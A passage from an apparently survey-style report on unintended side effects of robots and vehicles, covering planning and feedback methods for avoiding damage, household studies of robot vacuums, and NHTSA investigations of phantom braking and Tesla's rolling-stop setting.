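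*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) lets the order of objectives depend on the place. In its example, a car puts travel time first on a highway and pedestrian safety first in a busy urban area. The planner makes a separate plan for each kind of place, joins the plans, and checks that the car can still reach its destination from everywhere. Plans that work separately can send the car in circles when joined. If that happens, the planner first revises the plan for the least important kind of place. The car can also infer from an expert's driving which kind of place it is in. A household robot could similarly put speed first in the garage and protecting the rug first in the living room. Somebody still has to choose the orders, and the paper's choice for construction zones is debatable because it ranks avoiding uneven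 surfaces above pedestrian safety.

### Learning what people mind

A robot that starts with no information about dirt must get the penalties from another source, and Saisubramanian and colleagues compare several. In each case, a statistical model then predicts the penalty for situations the feedback did not cover.

| Source | What it asks of the person | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | Give a number for a randomly chosen action | Most people don't know the exact number |
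| Strict approval | Reject every action with a side effect | Mild and severe effects get the same penalty |
| Lenient approval | Reject only actions with severe effects | The robot learns nothing about mild ones |
| Correction | Watch the robot and step in with a better action | The robot treats every other action there as bad, and anything the person lets pass as acceptable |
| Demonstration | Do the whole task a few times | The robot treats any difference from its own plan as a side effect, and learns nothing about places the person did not go |
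| Exploration | Set penalties in a simulator, then leave the robot to try things | Wrong penalties carry over into real use, and trying things on a real rug dirties it |

A robot can misinterpret a correct demonstration. If an owner pushes the box around the left side of the rug and the robot had planned to go around the right, the robot will label its own route as harmful, even though that route also avoids the rug.

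In the simulations, correction needed the least feedback. Exact penalties and strict approval reduced side effects considerably after 500 answers, but lenient approval did worse because it left out mild effects. Demonstration did not always minimise side effects, even with more feedback, but it was still better than no learning. When the robot couldn't completely avoid the rug, strict approval also did worse, because a robot that gives every bad action the same penalty cannot choose the least bad one.

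The number of answers a method uses is a poor measure of the effort it requires from people. Correction uses few answers but requires someone to watch the robot constantly. The researchers allowed up to 7,000 answers, which would take a person nearly ten hours at five seconds each. A program supplied all the feedback in place of real people, and it was always accurate.

Feedback also fails if the robot's description of the room leaves out the relevant feature. Without information about floor surfaces, the robot cannot learn that pushing a box is fine on wood but bad on a rug, because it receives both approval and disapproval for what looks like the same action in the same state. Saisubramanian and colleagues noted in their 2021 overview that the robot's sensitivity to side effects then depends on how it combines these conflicting signals.

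Anand and Saisubramanian proposed that the robot choose which states to ask about and what format to use. It groups similar states and asks more often in the groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It then picks a format, such as asking the person to rank two actions or tracking where the person looks. A format scores higher if the person is likely to respond to it, and lower if it takes more effort or if the robot's model did not match the person's answers after earlier uses of it. Formats that the robot has rarely tried get a bonus.

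Choosing the format this way matched or beat the alternatives in four simulated tasks. Mixing formats usually helped, but demonstration worked better before correction in one task and after it in another, so a designer could not easily have fixed the best order in advance. A robot that avoided vases incurred an average task cost of 63, against 36 for one that ignored them, which is a larger difference than the researchers suggest when they write that their method does not affect performance "substantially". The method uses fixed weights, so it did not limit that loss as slack would have. The researchers also assumed that feedback is immediate and accurate, and left tests with real users for later.

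### Changing the room instead of the robot

If a rug covers the entire floor, feedback cannot keep the box off it, but the owner can cover the rug or roll it up. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein turned this idea, called environment shaping, into an algorithm with two thresholds. The robot's slack, *δ*_A, is how much worse it may perform its task after the change than before. The person's tolerance, *δ*_D, is the largest side-effect penalty the person will accept.

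The robot and the person take turns:

1. The robot plans its task and shows the person some sample runs.
2. The person estimates the penalty. If it is no more than *δ*_D, they stop.
3. Otherwise, the person selects the change with the greatest net benefit, which is the expected reduction in penalty minus the cost of the change.
4. The robot plans again. If it can no longer do the task within *δ*_A, they undo the change and try another.

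They also stop when no change is worth its cost, and keep the best arrangement they have found. In the simulated room, covering a rug costs 0.2 per unit of area and removing it costs 0.4. Suppose a push across a 10-unit rug incurs a penalty of 5. A protective sheet costs 2 and leaves a net benefit of 3, whereas removal costs 4 and leaves a net benefit of 1. On a 30-unit rug, the sheet would cost 6, more than the penalty, so the owner would do better to tolerate the dirt. If the robot pushes boxes every day, the cost is spread over many runs and the sheet becomes worthwhile.

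The person needed at most five sample runs to find a change that prevented the side effect, with 24 possible changes to the room and both thresholds at zero. Limiting the search to three varied changes worked about as well and halved the number of trials in the longer searches. A robot that learned from 500 pieces of feedback did worse, but the test favoured shaping because that robot's description of the room did not include the rug and zero slack ruled out any longer route.

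The researchers also simulated a car driving over potholes with a slack of 25 percent. Trying every available change removed the side effects after ten sample runs, while trying only four changes just reduced them. Raising the car's slack reduced the penalty more than adjusting the person's threshold did. The method also worked with up to 300 cars, where the benefits add up across vehicles. Filling a pothole costs four times as much as lowering the speed limit for it, so the repair may be worthwhile only on busy roads.

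Shaping the environment suits an owner who controls the room and can foresee what the robot will do there. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a permanent change can interfere with later tasks or other machines, and can cause new side effects. Only one person chooses the changes in the algorithm, so a protective sheet that satisfies the robot's owner could still trip a visitor.

### Measuring change without asking anybody

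Another line of research, mostly from before 2021, penalises the robot for changing its environment in general. The robot maximises its task reward minus *β* × *d*, where *d* measures how far its actions have moved the world from a baseline and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarises the two best-known measures of *d*. Relative reachability penalises a robot for cutting off states it could otherwise have reached. Attainable utility preservation penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, on the theory that an action that affects many goals probably affects something people care about.

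Either measure can protect a rug that nobody has told the robot to avoid. If the robot cannot wash the rug, dirtying it puts every state with a clean rug out of reach. But relative reachability also penalises the robot if the box scrapes dried mud off the floor, because the robot cannot put the mud back. Any owner would welcome that change. If the robot leaves the box in front of the bathroom door, it can always move the box again, so the measure assigns little or no penalty, even if this annoys someone waiting to get in.

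*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that this literature uses the baseline to measure impact rather than to evaluate performance, so adding mud and removing it can lead to states equally far from the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) tries to penalise only harmful changes. At each step it compares the result of an action with the result of doing nothing for that step, which avoids penalising the robot repeatedly for one effect. It then uses estimated values of the resulting states to decide whether the change was harmful. *Calibrating Conservatism* keeps a general penalty but adjusts its weight as the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur.

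Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their own method with a weighted penalty based on relative reachability, which performed poorly. The comparison is weak evidence about the original measure, because they replaced its measure of change with penalties learned from feedback. They had to do this because the side effects in their tests were irreversible. With a perfect model of the penalties, the weighted penalty method sometimes came close to the best possible result.

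Methods that ask people have the opposite weakness, because they miss side effects that nobody reports. If the robot learns from corrections, an owner who looks at their phone while the box crosses the rug teaches it that crossing is acceptable. A downstairs neighbour who hears the box scraping cannot give feedback. The slack method also considers only immediate effects, so it would miss a floorboard that cracks after a month of heavy boxes.

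*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) describes a compromise that protects other parties' ability to reach their own goals. In its example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner that minimises how many of the animals' goals it puts out of reach will clean up a few patches of oil, without any feedback from the beaver. This works only because the model represents oil and the researchers wrote the animals' possible goals by hand. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) similarly argues that a system should weigh other people's welfare and freedom to act rather than conform to each of their preferences.

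*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied software agents whose favours for other teams could harm absent parties. In favours that could hurt an absent team, penalising such harm cut its rate from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. Part of this improvement came from helping less, as the agents did 70.5 percent of favours instead of 77.5. An automatic check that reported downstream errors seemed to let agents keep helping while choosing safer ways to do it. For a household robot, a camera that compares the rug before and after a task might serve a similar purpose.

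### When users disagree

The slack method uses one set of penalties and one slack, although most rooms have more than one user. If one housemate gives dirt on the rug a penalty of 10 and another gives it 0, a model trained on equal amounts of feedback from both will settle near 5, which matches neither housemate's view. *Fair Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes training on human feedback more generally, because it tends to treat disagreement between evaluators as noise.

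A designer can instead fix a rule in advance. In one set of instructions, *MAP* (2025) tells a language model acting as a care robot to serve residents with conflicting requests in alphabetical order. In another, roommates have agreed on 70 degrees as the normal temperature for the house. The alphabetical rule is predictable, but it puts the same residents last every time. It also works better for requests that the robot can meet in turn than for outcomes that all residents share, such as whether a rug stays clean.

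In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025), the robot weighs people's reasons as well as their preferences. Each preference and each reason starts with a score between 0 and 1. Supporting reasons raise a preference's score, and opposing reasons lower it. If *τ* (tau) is the preference's starting score and the supporting strength exceeds the opposing strength by *x*, the final score is *τ* + (1 − *τ*) × *x*²/(1 + *x*²).

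Suppose one housemate wants the fast route because guests are about to arrive, and another wants the clean route, which goes around the rug, because the rug is new. Both preferences start at 0.5. If the reason about the guests has a strength of 0.8 and the reason about the rug 0.6, the preferences end at about 0.70 and 0.63, and the robot takes the fast route. If the guests cancel, the first reason drops to 0, the preference for the fast route falls back to 0.5, and the robot takes the clean route. Either housemate can see why the robot chose its route by inspecting the reasons, which an average would not show.

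Civit and colleagues demonstrate the method with a robot that mediates between a caregiver and a care recipient during a frailty assessment. They also show that changing the starting scores can change the outcome. Whoever sets the scores therefore has considerable power over the result, and in a care home that is more likely to be the caregiver than the care recipient.

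## Robot vacuums in people's homes

People have had robot vacuums at home long enough for there to be evidence of what they do when a real robot, unlike the imagined one in the survey, makes a mess on their floor. The evidence consists of a few widely reported accidents and several studies in which researchers visited households, some of them for months.

### Dog mess, hair and door paint

In August 2016, a Facebook post by Jesse Newton of Little Rock, Arkansas, drew wide attention to one side effect of robot vacuums: they can spread pet feces through a home. His family's Roomba, made by iRobot, started cleaning at 1:30 every night. According to KTVU's *Dad's post about dog poop, Roomba vacuum goes viral*, it ran over feces that the family's puppy had left on a living-room rug not long before. Newton found out at about 3 a.m., when his four-year-old climbed into bed smelling of it. The robot's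 wheels had left trails 25 feet long, and the soiled places Newton listed included the floorboards and toy boxes.

The robot had performed its task correctly. It started on time and, according to Oregon State University's repository, completed its cleaning cycle. Splinter reported that the machine is designed for dust and small debris and did not detect what it had run into. Because it covered the floor thoroughly, which is what an owner pays for, it also spread the mess farther.

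People can wash most of this mess away, but the robot can't, and it needs cleaning too. Fox News' *The strange tale of the Roomba 'pooptastrophe'* cited another owner who complained that the mess gets stuck in the treads and brushes. Newton advised other owners to stop the robot immediately if this happened to them, according to ABC13's *Man shares horrifying tale after Roomba vacuum tracks poop across home* (2016). Hervieux's *How Roomba Caused a 'Pooptastrophe'* (2016) reported that before the accident, his wife had thought of the robot as a "lifesaver" because their son dropped crumbs everywhere and the dog shed fur. Jezebel's *Beware the Foul, Home-Trashing Alliance of Roomba and Pet Poop* cited an owner of four cats who still said her Roomba did "an amazing job" apart from the occasional mess. She presumably tolerates the robot because it cleans well on all the other days.

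A more dangerous accident happened in Changwon, South Korea, on 3 January 2015. A 52-year-old woman was asleep on her floor when a robot vacuum sucked in 5 centimetres of her hair. She had forgotten that the machine was set to run, according to The Register's *Robot vacuum cleaner EATS WOMAN* (2015). The pain woke her, and she called the fire department because she could not free herself. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) reported that two paramedics removed her hair from the nozzle, and that she lost several strands but escaped serious injury.

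When a robot vacuum became tangled in a woman's hair, the fire service presumed that its sensors had identified the hair as dust, according to *Robot vacuum cleaner attacks woman* (2015). If so, the vacuum was doing something close to its intended job, which includes picking up loose hair, but it lacked the information that this hair was attached to a person. Hair grows back, but the woman could not free herself, and the rescuers had to take the machine apart. The repository lists the machine as a Roomba. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, also called it a Roomba at first, then added a statement from iRobot that it was not one of the company's models.

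The repository also includes a more mundane case from 2016, in which Roombas in American homes again completed their cleaning cycles but chipped paint off the bottoms of doors. An owner can repaint a door, but the next run may chip it again. The entry does not record how the owners reacted. Bauwens and Fink (2012), in *Will Your Household Adopt Your New Robot?*, stated that a Roomba does not scratch furniture and breaks only very fragile objects. Other households' experience suggests that this understates the damage.

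### Six months with a Roomba

For *Domestic Robot Ecology*, Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010) gave Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta and visited each five times over six months, except for one household that dropped out before the last visit, for a total of 149 visits. The researchers interviewed people about their routines, asked them to mark on a floor plan where they ran the robot, and collected ratings from 48 adults.

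*Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) used a similar design with nine households around Lausanne, Switzerland. The researchers conducted 44 interviews, and the households kept diaries that recorded 634 cleaning tasks. In both studies, the participants had agreed to try a robot and got it free. They were probably more favourable towards the robots than the average person, and they never had to decide whether a robot was worth its price.

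In Atlanta, the robots broke a full-sized mirror, damaged furniture and sucked up toys. Householders forgave such accidents for about the first month because they thought the robot was still learning about its surroundings. They seem to have been mistaken, since Sung and colleagues note that the robot could not map a house. If the second month went better than the first, it was probably because people had moved things out of the way. In the survey on splashing robots, about a third of respondents said that their trust might suffer if side effects did not decrease over time.

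The complaints in Switzerland were more about living with the robot than about damage. Most people found the noise annoying, although a 71-year-old woman liked it because it gave her the impression that the robot was working. One couple wanted the robot to clean the ground floor while they slept upstairs, but it woke them. Running it while everyone was out avoided the noise, but some people did not trust it alone in the house or felt that a machine moving around by itself intruded on their privacy. Several did not want the charging station in the living room, where guests would see it. The robot also sometimes dropped dust when it climbed from a hard floor onto a carpet.

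Noise violates a preference without damaging anything, so a survey that asked only about splashes would miss it.

### What people changed for the robot

Many households altered their homes to suit the robot. In *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021) also found such changes in 24 Danish households. Of these, 21 already owned robot vacuums, robot lawnmowers or both, and three borrowed a robot vacuum for ten days.

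| Change | Problem it addressed | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the tassels off a rug | The robot got stuck on the fringe | Atlanta |
| Putting a book under a lamp | The robot got stuck trying to climb onto it | Atlanta |
| Fixing a Wi-Fi unit to the wall | The robot got tangled in its cables | Switzerland |
| Removing door thresholds | The robot could not get from room to room | Denmark |
| Buying new legs for a couch | The robot did not fit underneath | Denmark |
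| Making special feet for loudspeakers | The robot scratched the speakers | Denmark |

Only the loudspeaker feet were clearly meant to protect the home from the robot. The other changes, like most of those in the three studies, helped the robot do its work. The motives overlap, because a loose cable can stop the robot and the robot can drag the cable. Sung and colleagues present the Atlanta changes partly as a response to accidents. But one Danish owner's reason for adapting the house was that the better the robot does its job, the less work is left for people.

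In the survey, three-quarters of respondents said they would fit a protective sheet to keep water off a wall. The household studies support the idea that people will change their surroundings for a robot, but are weaker evidence that people will do so just to prevent a side effect, when the robot would finish its task either way.

Households vary a lot in how willing they are to adapt their homes to a robot vacuum. Bauwens and Fink report that the three Swiss households that fully adopted the robot either had a suitable home or adapted it, and that none of the other households made similar changes. The longer 2013 paper on the same households describes a partial exception. A 71-year-old woman felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into stacks of magazines that had stood in her living room for more than two years, so she cleared them away. She still stopped using the robot after about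 three months.

The Danish owners were more enthusiastic, and none of the 24 households thought the robot created more work than it was worth. But Schneiders and colleagues recruited partly through Facebook groups for robot owners, and people who have stopped using their robots are unlikely to belong to one. Even among these owners, at least four households were unwilling or unable to alter their homes. One of them closed the bathroom door because the robot could get in but not out.

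Whether a change to the home is permanent seems to matter a great deal. Removing a threshold takes effort once and helps on every later run. Clearing toys and cables off the floor takes effort before each run, so the effort per run doesn't fall with frequent use. Some people accept the routine. A single man in Switzerland put his coffee table on the sofa before every run for six months. Others find it hard to keep up. One Danish owner failed to clear the lawn, and the robot mower ruined a towel.

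### Why some people stopped

After six months, three of the nine Swiss households used the robot routinely, four used it occasionally and two had stopped. Among the 15 people whose ratings the researchers could use, the average usefulness rating fell from 5.2 out of 7 just after the first try to 4.2 at the end. A household's earlier cleaning habits did not predict whether it kept using the robot. The single man, who had vacuumed about once a month, now ran the robot daily, while a family that had vacuumed every day gave up on it after a few tries.

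Expectations may have mattered more. Before seeing the robot, people in the households that later rejected it gave it the highest overall ratings, averaging 5.7 out of 7, while people in the households that later adopted it averaged 4.5. The adopters may have been less disappointed because they expected less, but there were too few households to be sure.

Damage was rarely the reason people stopped using their robot vacuums. One person who rejected the robot told Bauwens and Fink, "I clean faster and better than Roomba." Another did not fully trust it and complained about its uncoordinated movements. A man in Atlanta said before the trial that he would rather not use a robot if he had to clear wires off the floor for it, and he stopped after a few runs largely for that reason. Another household was satisfied with the cleaning but gave up after five months because of frequent technical failures.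 The closest case to a side effect was a Swiss woman who chose to keep her rug instead of the robot because the robot released dust on it.

Fink et al. and Sung et al. describe little serious damage in their 39 households, so few participants had to decide whether to keep a robot that caused it. These studies therefore don't show that people tolerate damage easily.

Some households kept the robot but limited where it ran. One in Atlanta had planned to run it on all three floors, but after six months used it only in busy areas such as the living room and the kitchen. The 71-year-old Swiss woman ran it only in the kitchen because she was afraid it would mark her Persian carpets. These owners accepted less cleaning in return for less trouble, which resembles slack but is measured in rooms instead of minutes.

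Affection for the robot also had some influence. In Atlanta, 13 households named their robot within two weeks, and people who still responded to it emotionally after several months were likely to put more effort into maintaining it. In Switzerland, only one woman named hers, apparently as a joke. The woman who moved her magazines was more patient with the robot because she was fond of it, but her fondness didn't make it useful to her.

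### When the maker already knows

According to The Next Web's *A Roomba tried to vacuum dog poop* (2016), the Newtons' puppy had apparently never soiled the living room before, so the family had little reason to expect that their Roomba would run into such a mess. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, already knew of the problem. A spokesman told the *Guardian*, "Quite honestly, we see this a lot." Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba admit that it smears shit around* reports him saying that the company generally told owners not to schedule the vacuum if they had dogs likely to make such a mess.

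Most of this difference comes from how often each party encounters such accidents. An accident that a household has once in ten years can be reported every week to a company with enough customers. The Newtons therefore did not anticipate the smearing, but the maker knew about it, as did some other owners who had reported the same thing in earlier years. The robot's description of the floor did not include smearing.

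The company's advice was sensible but left owners to prevent the problem themselves. Cleaning at night, while nobody is in the way, is one of the main attractions of a robot vacuum. The advice also assumes that owners can predict their dogs' behaviour, although the spokesman said that "with animals anything can happen". An owner whose dog had never had an accident would probably have ignored the advice.

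Once a maker knows that its product regularly smears pet mess, it is fair to call this a known defect. iRobot later made avoiding pet mess a selling point of new models, but that does not help people who keep an older one. The repository records another smearing incident in 2019. The maker's knowledge matters mainly for judging who should have prevented the smearing.

### Cameras and disagreements at home

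To avoid dog mess, a robot vacuum has to distinguish it from things it should clean up, and a camera is an obvious way to do this. But a camera can also record people, and they may object to being recorded more than to having a dirty floor.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, asked 15 American households how they would design a home robot that respected their privacy. The 36 participants, aged 3 to 67, came with others from their household to a laboratory that resembled a living room. There they met a wheeled touchscreen robot that a researcher openly controlled. They marked on their own floor plans where the robot could go, and discussed scenarios such as a robot hearing someone plan a surprise party.

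All the participants worried about a robot that could roam. Unlike a smart speaker, which stays where its owner puts it, a robot may enter a room at a private moment. Some disliked its presence even apart from any recording, and one woman said having it in the same space was "kind of weird when you want to be alone". Almost every household suggested restricting the robot to certain rooms or times, but a robot parked just outside a forbidden bedroom might still pick up what happens inside. Almost all also wanted physical controls, such as a lens cover, an off button or removable storage, because they did not trust a software setting alone.

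People's tolerance depended partly on what they would get in return. Several households that had first excluded the robot from bedrooms or bathrooms reconsidered when they imagined it cleaning those rooms. Others could not think of any chore worth the loss of privacy.

Members of the same household sometimes marked different rooms on the floor plan and failed to agree. One mother suggested sending the robot to her 11-year-old daughter's room to monitor her. The daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off, and the mother then wondered who should be allowed to turn it on and off. In another household, two teenage brothers rejected the living room as a place to keep the robot. The elder explained that their father, who had not come to the session, was always in that room and wouldn't like it.

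A robot that learned its limits from its main user would probably miss objections from the rest of the household. In 17 of the 20 Danish households with more than one person, one person was responsible for the robot, and in two homes the partner messaged that person to ask them to start the vacuum. The rest of the family lives with the noise and the camera but, much like bystanders, gives the robot little or no feedback. Fink and colleagues found that shared homes were also harder to adapt for the robot, because everybody had to agree to move a troublesome carpet.

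Many of Li and colleagues' participants expected their views to change as they got used to the robot. One couple thought they would eventually stop noticing whether it was capturing sensitive information such as financial documents. They based this prediction on a single session of at most about two hours, but the Swiss households' attention had faded similarly, and they came to describe the Roomba as "just another cleaning tool". A family that stops paying attention to its robot will still notice a chipped door but may not notice a recording, so people could become more relaxed about the camera even if the robot records just as much.

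## Cars that brake without cause or roll through stop signs

Many cars now have driver-assistance systems, which steer, brake or accelerate while a human driver stays responsible. Motor Authority points out that Tesla's Full Self-Driving is one of these systems, despite its name. Thousands of drivers have reported that such systems brake when nothing is in the way. Some Teslas also rolled through stop signs because their drivers had switched on a setting that allowed it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated the braking in Teslas for four years and closed the case without a recall. Tesla issued a recall over the rolling stops within weeks of its first meeting with the agency about them.

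### How a car comes to brake for nothing

In simplified terms, the car's software uses sensor data to estimate the likelihood that something is in the car's path, and brakes when the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real obstacles but causes more false alarms. Because real obstacles are rare, even an accurate system can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a car meets 10,000 dark patches on the road, of which one is an obstacle and the rest are shadows. If the software always recognises the obstacle and mistakes one shadow in a thousand for one, the car will brake about ten times for shadows and once for the obstacle. As with the gulls in Boston, the goal of not hitting things is legitimate.

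Drivers call braking without cause "phantom braking". *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the NHTSA report that closed the Tesla investigation, describes the typical complaint, in which a car at highway speed slows by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road.

That range runs from gentle braking to a near-maximum stop. Losing 10 mph over three seconds takes about 0.15 *g* (1 *g* is the acceleration of gravity). Losing 20 mph in one second takes about 0.9 *g*, close to the hardest stop ordinary tyres allow on a dry road. In its *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for the peak and average deceleration in 148 video clips of false slowdowns. The closing report does not include those figures, so it is unclear how many of the events were mild.

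NHTSA noted that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A shadow reflects no radar signal, so dropping the radar may have removed a useful check, though the agency did not conclude that this was the cause. Vehicles with radar can also brake without cause. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes trucks whose software reverted to a default setting that placed the radar farther to the left than it was, so the trucks could brake for objects in the next lane.

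### The investigations

NHTSA opened the Tesla investigation in February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reports 354 complaints in nine months about an estimated 416,000 cars, although the closing report gives 314 for the same date. Tesla released software updates that February and March to reduce the unexpected braking. New reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that closing it did not rule out a safety defect.

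NHTSA began investigating Honda in the same month as Tesla. Its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) listed 278 complaints and six crashes among about 1.7 million cars. In 2024 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, and widened it to almost 3 million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. A second Honda case reached the same stage in January 2025, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) gives the complaint figures for that second case.

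| Vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA | Alleged crashes, all sources | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–22 | 1,182 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, up to 2022 | 1,294 | 47 | Upgraded in 2024; apparently still open |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–23 | 106 | 3 | Upgraded in January 2025; pending that December |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | 18 at opening | 24 | Opened in 2023; still active in 2026 |

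Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported the truck figures and one death among the truck cases. NHTSA also looked into the Fisker Ocean, an electric SUV. According to The Brake Report, the maker went bankrupt during the inquiry and gave incomplete answers, and the agency closed the case after identifying more than 20 reports.

Complaints about Teslas concern adaptive cruise control and related features, which act only after the driver engages them. Complaints about Hondas concern automatic emergency braking, which runs in the background to prevent a collision. A Tesla driver can therefore avoid the needless braking by driving without cruise control, while a Honda driver has to turn off a safety feature.

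### From a jolt to a lawsuit

Drivers report fright and danger more than discomfort, as one would expect from people who write to a safety regulator. In vindecoder.site's *2020 Honda Accord Complaint* (2024), the car was going about 20 mph when it braked to a stop in the middle of the road and threw the owner into the seat belt. No car was behind, but the owner was afraid of what would have happened if one had been. In *NHTSA Complaint #11579196*, a CR-V braked abruptly halfway through an intersection, and the driver pressed the accelerator to keep it from stopping there.

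Tesla drivers typically did the same, according to NHTSA. Pressing the accelerator limits the loss of speed, but only if the driver reacts within a second or two. Drivers who have experienced phantom braking therefore have a reason to keep a foot over the pedal, which takes away some of the rest that cruise control is supposed to provide.

Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord* reported that some owners in a class action against Honda said they had stopped driving their cars, even though a button turns the automatic braking system off. According to Honda, one plaintiff sold his Accord to a dealer without mentioning the phantom braking, which passed the problem on to the next driver.

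Honda argued that no such system can be perfect and that the owner's manual warns of its limits, and the jury found in Honda's favour in April 2026. The verdict settled a civil claim by owners in certain states, but it did not decide whether the cars have a safety defect under federal law. Honda had also told the regulator, NHTSA, that some customers may not have understood the system well enough. Many of those customers, however, said that dealers had described the braking as normal operation. If the braking is normal, understanding the system better would not make it less frightening.

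Three months after the verdict, the company offered a software fix for the models and years that the lawsuit covered. American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin for dealers dated 24 July, said that "software programming issues" might cause the cars to slow down unexpectedly. A week later American Honda replaced that description of a fault with something closer to a preference, saying the update was meant to "enhance driver experience" by changing when, or how strongly, the car slows down. Both versions list the same program numbers, so the software appears to be identical.

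Turning the system off also means losing its protection against crashes. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, says automatic emergency braking prevents "countless crashes", and a 2024 rule requires it in all new passenger vehicles. In 2026 the agency gave large carmakers two more years to comply, until September 2031, because the technology had progressed less than expected. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, from NHTSA, presents the delay as a way to ensure a safe rollout.

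### A setting that some drivers chose

The rolling stop was a deliberate feature. Tesla introduced it in October 2020 in a test version of Full Self-Driving, and it let a car pass through an all-way stop, an intersection where every approach has a stop sign, without fully stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
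2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph, about the speed of a slow jog.
4. The system detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Drivers enabled the function by choosing the "Assertive" driving style over "Chill" or "Average", according to Motor Authority.

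These conditions make the feature sound careful, and human drivers often roll through stop signs with less checking. A full stop also has risks, as the rear-end collisions in California suggest. But conditions 4 and 5 depend on what the system detects, so they do not protect a cyclist whom the cameras miss. That cyclist may be relying on the car to stop.

Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars. The recall was a software update that disabled the rolling-stop function. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or field reports related to the function. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). NHTSA said the function increased the risk of a crash.

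The lack of known crashes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, even if the cars had made a million rolling stops without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about three per million. Nobody has published the number of rolling stops, and many of the 53,822 cars may never have had the setting switched on.

A driver who chose the setting wanted the car to roll through stop signs, so the rolling did not go against the driver's preferences. The side effect was the added risk to everyone else at the intersection, who had not chosen the setting.

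### An unreasonable risk to safety

Tesla told owners in a letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had decided the cars had a defect "which relates to motor vehicle safety". The phrase comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which requires a manufacturer that finds such a defect to notify owners and provide a remedy. The Act defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury when an accident happens.

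The Act gives no figure for "unreasonable". In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. The number that counts as significant depends on the circumstances, including how important the part is to safe driving. Failures caused by owners' misuse also count if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable.

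NHTSA applied the same idea of foreseeable misuse to Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role, and judged the system's controls and warnings insufficient in some circumstances. If a maker is responsible for misuse it could have foreseen, it is hard to see how it could escape responsibility for a setting it designed and offered.

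The test for a safety defect is meant to protect the public, so it does not depend on whether users mind the effect. A driver may accept rolling stops, but that does not mean that a cyclist at the junction has accepted the risk. Nor does a driver's anger at phantom braking make it a safety defect.

A manufacturer can recall vehicles after few reports and no injuries. Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks after eight reports of unintended braking, none involving an injury. It estimated that 0.1 percent of the trucks, or about six, had the fault. Tesla and NHTSA together had nearly 26,000 reports of unexpected braking when the agency closed its case.

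Neither the rolling stops nor Tesla's phantom braking had caused a known crash, yet only the rolling stops led to a recall in 2022. Tesla and NHTSA based that recall on the risk of a crash. When NHTSA closed the braking case, it instead cited what had happened on the road. The cars stayed in their lanes, drivers overrode the braking, and the following vehicles did not come close enough to collide.

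The remedies differ, which may justify part of this. Tesla could remove the rolling stop without making the cars worse at avoiding obstacles. To remove every false braking event, it would need better detection or a higher threshold for braking, and a higher threshold would make the cars miss more real obstacles. The procedure also differed in that Tesla itself declared the rolling stop a defect, after the two meetings. NHTSA never made a formal decision on either behaviour. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* mentions an earlier recall over phantom braking in 2021, so that behaviour is not always exempt.

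A year after the rolling-stop recall, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving. The reasons included driving straight on from a turn-only lane and, again, not stopping completely, according to Fortune (2023). Tesla acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* that some manoeuvres could infringe "local traffic laws or customs" and so increase the risk of a collision. Customs matter because people on the road predict what a car will do from what cars usually do there.

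### What complaint counts leave out

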